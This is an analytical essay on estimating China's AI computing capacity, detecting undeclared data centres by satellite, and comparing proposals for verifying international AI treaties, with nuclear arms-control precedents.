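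Some of the capacity is idle. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) puts the overall utilisation of computing facilities at 71.4 percent, without defining utilisation. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) reports that usage varies widely among AI computing centres, especially among those built by local governments or state-owned platforms. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes high vacancy in ordinary data centres alongside a shortage of AI capacity.

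The official total measures capacity, so idle chips don't make it false. But anyone who used it to estimate how much AI work China does would get too high a figure.

### Comparing the total with counts of chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from spring 2026, estimates how many AI chips Chinese organisations have bought, smuggled, made or rented. It measures them in H100-equivalents.

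| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

If the ministry counts only computers inside China, the rented chips don't belong in the comparison. The other three groups come to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the official total published in April converts to:

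1,882 × 10^18 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) = about 1.9 million H100-equivalents

The two figures differ by only about 5 percent, but this is partly luck. The three groups would total 1.1 million at the bottom of their ranges and 3 million at the top. The official figure is uncertain too. If the ministry used data-sheet speeds that assume a chip can skip many of the zeros, the true total would be only about 950,000. If it counts only chips installed in data centres, its figure should be noticeably lower than a count of chips sold.

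ChinaTalk is confident of its own total only to within an order of magnitude. A companion article by Nick Corvino reached nearly the same 2.8 million by working backwards from the computing needed to train and serve China's models. The two estimates were prepared independently, which makes their agreement more valuable, but the second doesn't separate chips in China from chips abroad well enough to test the ministry's figure.

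The official total and the chip count can therefore be reconciled for spring 2026, but there is too little evidence to verify the official total. A fivefold exaggeration would be hard to reconcile with the chip count, but one of 50 percent would fall well within the count's margin of error.

The growth since then is harder to check. Between the April announcement and the end of September, the official total rose by 710 EFLOPS, or about 720,000 H100-equivalents in 16-bit terms. That is about 80 percent of what ChinaTalk estimated Chinese chipmakers had sold in total up to the spring. Nvidia H200 orders still pending at the time, which ChinaTalk left out, might explain part of the rise. Checking the figure would require recent sales data from every large supplier.

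### Chinese sites identified from images

Satellite images account for only a small part of the total. The best-documented site is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) identified four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment and estimated their IT power at 286 megawatts. They excluded a northern zone of nearly identical buildings because it had far fewer cooling towers. Vapour above a tower and the coloured marks of moving fans suggested that some of the four buildings were running.

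Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power in operation at 170 megawatts and the computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye inferred the chips from Huawei's sales, assuming that each chip came into use four months after it was sold.

The type of chip matters even more in China than in the United States. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Oracle's buildings at Abilene have about 1,230. An analyst who measured Horinger's power perfectly but assumed it used the same Nvidia chips as Abilene would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of 2.6.

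Cottier and Bye searched broadly across China's main data-centre hubs and thought only two other sites were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If all three had 100,000 H100-equivalents, they would hold little more than a tenth of the official total for September.

Most of China's AI computing must therefore be at smaller sites. According to TechNode, 52 facilities had more than 10,000 AI chips each in mid-2026. They would have had to average about 21,000 H100-equivalents each to supply even half of the official total at that time. A public list of the 52, with locations and power capacities, would let outsiders check each one, much as INPE's maps let anyone check a clearing in the Amazon.

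Total data-centre power offers another rough test of China's official computing total. Everlyn and colleagues report that published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, and they count over 24 gigawatts at more than 1,000 facilities. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, the official total would need about 5.5 gigawatts. Both that total and one three times as large would fit within Everlyn and colleagues' count.

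### Finding sites that nobody has declared

A forest map covers all land, so it can show a clearing that no government has reported, whereas a list of data centres starts from places analysts already have some reason to examine. Epoch AI's list covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

Even so, Epoch AI argues that the largest sites are hard to hide because they need so much cooling equipment. If each fan removed as much heat as those on Google's cooling towers in Omaha, a site would need about 130 fans, each more than 5 metres across, to remove a gigawatt of heat. It would also need a large electricity supply and many months of visible construction.

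But the Federation of American Scientists warns that even a site that is hard to disguise can be hard to find. Epoch AI's argument is strongest once somebody has a location to check, which might come from an informant or a customs record.

The argument is also weaker for smaller sites, which are harder to tell from other buildings, yet 28 megawatts of H100s can reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. According to Everlyn and colleagues, Chinese builders routinely deliver 100-megawatt data centres in under 12 months. This speed shortens the warning time, and an analyst comparing images taken a year apart could miss the whole construction phase.

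Change detection works poorly when an operator reuses an existing building, as xAI did in Memphis, and a search for cooling fans would miss Amazon's standard buildings. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) mention that a government could also hide a site by building it underground, concealing its cooling or placing it beside other heavy users of energy. They also warn that a developer could spread its chips across many small sites.

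Nobody could search a large country by eye often enough, so Wasil and colleagues suggest software that classifies images automatically. They don't say how often it would mistake a factory or warehouse for a data centre. Joshua Clymer's image classifier missed the smallest data centres in its test, and its reported results cover only missed data centres. An inspector would also need to know the false-alarm rate, and none appears to have been published for a nationwide search.

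### Why most alarms would be false

Large AI data centres are so rare that even accurate software would produce mostly false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is:

Share real = (targets × detection rate) ÷ (targets × detection rate + other buildings × false-alarm rate)

Suppose a country has a million large industrial and commercial buildings, and ten of them are undeclared AI data centres. Software scans them all, detecting 90 percent of the data centres and wrongly flagging 1 percent of the other buildings. It finds nine data centres and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real.

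Further checks can narrow the list. In the table, where all the rates are invented, analysts first examine sharper images of every flagged building, then look for unexplained power connections or chip purchases.

| Check | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Data centres left | False alarms left | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search | 90% | 1% | 9.0 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Analysts with sharper images | 90% | 1% | 8.1 | 100 | 7% |
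| Power and purchase records | 90% | 5% | 7.3 | 5 | 59% |

The second check is affordable. If each building needs one square kilometre of commercial imagery at $15, images for 10,000 alarms would cost $150,000. Even at $300 per building, they would cost $3 million. Sending inspectors to all 10,000 buildings would be infeasible.

Each check also misses some real data centres, and together they miss almost three of the ten. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the checks' errors are unrelated. Both the software and the analysts might mistake a chemical plant with rows of cooling towers and its own substation for a data centre, and the plant might then show up in the power records too.

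If only 5 percent of the buildings were new, limiting the search to them would cut the number of false alarms from 10,000 to about 500. But the software would then miss every data centre in a converted factory.

### What three treaty proposals ask of satellites

Researchers have described in some detail how countries might verify a treaty on AI. Three of the main proposals rely on satellites to different degrees, largely because they differ on whether searching for secret buildings is a good way to find secret computing.

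Wasil and colleagues give images the largest role. They consider two violations, unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training, and sort ten verification methods by how much cooperation each one needs. The group that a country can use without the other side's permission includes satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. A second group requires access for inspectors to data centres, chip factories and AI developers, and a third requires special chips that report their location or any unauthorised use.

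In this scheme, satellites would look for undeclared data centres and chip factories. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because large numbers of chips give off heat that is hard to mask. That seems too optimistic for finding unknown sites, since other factories also give off heat. Infrared is more useful for checking whether a building already under suspicion is running.

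Once analysts had found a site, inspectors would assess its size and check its hardware. Energy data could give a rough estimate of how much computing the site does, although Wasil and colleagues expect coarse measurements to reveal only large violations. They also think inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect a forbidden training run.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They argue that hidden data centres may be hard to detect, and that developers will increasingly be able to train one model across many sites. Chips are also closer to the activity that a treaty would regulate, and few companies can make them.

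Their system would work in stages:

1. Countries declare their AI chips, and inspectors visit data centres to count them. For new chips, the count can start at the factory.
2. Security cameras, or location checks built into the chips, show whether the chips stay where they should. A chip could prove its rough location by how quickly it answers servers in different parts of the world.
3. Data centres keep a register of what their chips do. Inspectors check it, for example by rerunning part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust.
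4. If the verified work accounts for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few remain for a forbidden training run.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast internal links but an external link that is only fast enough to answer users' questions, and too slow for joining a large training run. Inspectors could confirm these limits without seeing the developer's code.

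Tracking chips is weakest at the initial count. ChinaTalk's estimates of smuggled chips range sevenfold, from 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100-equivalents. About 18,600, or 4 percent of its central estimate, are enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If a country left that many smuggled chips out of its declaration, the later stages of tracking would not cover them. Location checks built into new chips can't solve this problem for existing chips that lack them.

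Satellites have the smallest role in Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They divide verification into checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking that no undeclared uses exist. The second task includes both accounting for the work of known data centres and ruling out hidden ones. They propose six layers, each of which could in a full version verify compliance by itself:

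- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Satellite images are among the "less robust" mechanisms that could supplement the six layers. This ranking is fair for the first task, because a picture of a roof can't show whether a developer described its training honestly. It is more debatable for hidden sites, because a power sensor can only measure the chips it is attached to. To learn of other chips, inspectors would depend on tracking them from the factory, on insiders or on intelligence. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how effective insiders and intelligence would be, and that many of the technical devices have yet to be built.

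| Method | Wasil and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Search for undeclared data centres and chip factories | Less reliable than tracking chips | Supplement to the six layers |
| Inspections and interviews | Visits to data centres, chip factories and developers | Counting chips and installing cameras | Interviews with staff |
| Chip records | Customs data and location tracking | Tracking chips from the factory onwards | Activity logs from features in the chips |
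| Power monitoring | Rough estimate of a site's computing | Weak evidence of what chips are doing | Sensors that test whether declared work adds up |
| Checks on training | Inspections with activity logs | Rerunning declared work, limiting connections | Intercepting data between chips, rerunning declared work |

Whether to search for buildings or track chips depends on the size of the violation that treaty verification must detect. If only a gigawatt site could do serious harm, satellites would have a good chance of finding it. If 28 megawatts is enough, Scher and Thiergart's case for tracking chips is stronger. But their system, unlike satellites, needs the monitored country's cooperation from the first day.

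### Nuclear inspections and arms-control treaties

States already report their nuclear activities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which routinely uses satellite images to evaluate those reports and plan its inspections, according to Wasil and colleagues. An image is useful in this system if it gives inspectors a reason to visit, even if it doesn't prove a violation.

The same sequence would work for data centres. Suppose a government declares a site with four cooling blocks and 100 megawatts, and a satellite image shows six blocks. The extra two might be spares, or might serve a new hall full of chips. Inspectors with a right of access could visit the site to find out.

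Access for inspectors also makes false alarms tolerable. In the hypothetical search, 12 suspected buildings remained at the end, and five of them were false alarms. Inspectors with a right of access could visit all 12. Without that right, a government would have to accuse another country publicly while expecting about four in ten of its accusations to be wrong.

Without site visits, satellite images often do not establish what a site is for. Wasil and colleagues recount how the Open Nuclear Network used commercial images to reveal new tunnelling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. The images were evidence of maintenance and possibly expansion, but they could not show what China intended to do there.

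Under START, a nuclear arms reduction treaty between Washington and Moscow, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and other means of monitoring, and the two exchanged data. Wasil and colleagues suggest similar commitments for AI. A treaty could also forbid countries to conceal a building's cooling equipment or power connections, whatever the building contains.

Unlike a missile silo, which has one purpose, a data centre can serve hospitals one month and train a forbidden model the next. Finding an unlisted data centre would therefore prove a violation only if the treaty required countries to declare every site above a certain size. The treaty could also set consequences for refusing a visit. Baker and colleagues note that there is a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation for presuming that a party that won't cooperate has something to hide.

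### Proposals from 2026 and chips rented abroad

Recent work on monitoring has focused on practical gaps rather than complete treaties. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as one of several tools for future AI agreements. ChinaTalk proposes a "Know Your Customer" rule, which the United States could adopt without a treaty, to make cloud companies identify who rents their chips.

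ChinaTalk estimates that over a third of the computing available to Chinese organisations is in other countries, much of it in Southeast Asia. A satellite can photograph a data centre in Malaysia, but even better images wouldn't identify the tenant. If a Chinese company leases chips there, a treaty that counts chips by location would assign them to Malaysia, while one that counts them by user would assign them to China. Everlyn and colleagues expect the capacity that large Chinese technology companies lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts.

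The companies that own the buildings know who their customers are but have little reason to publish that information. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves firms based in China, and none would answer.
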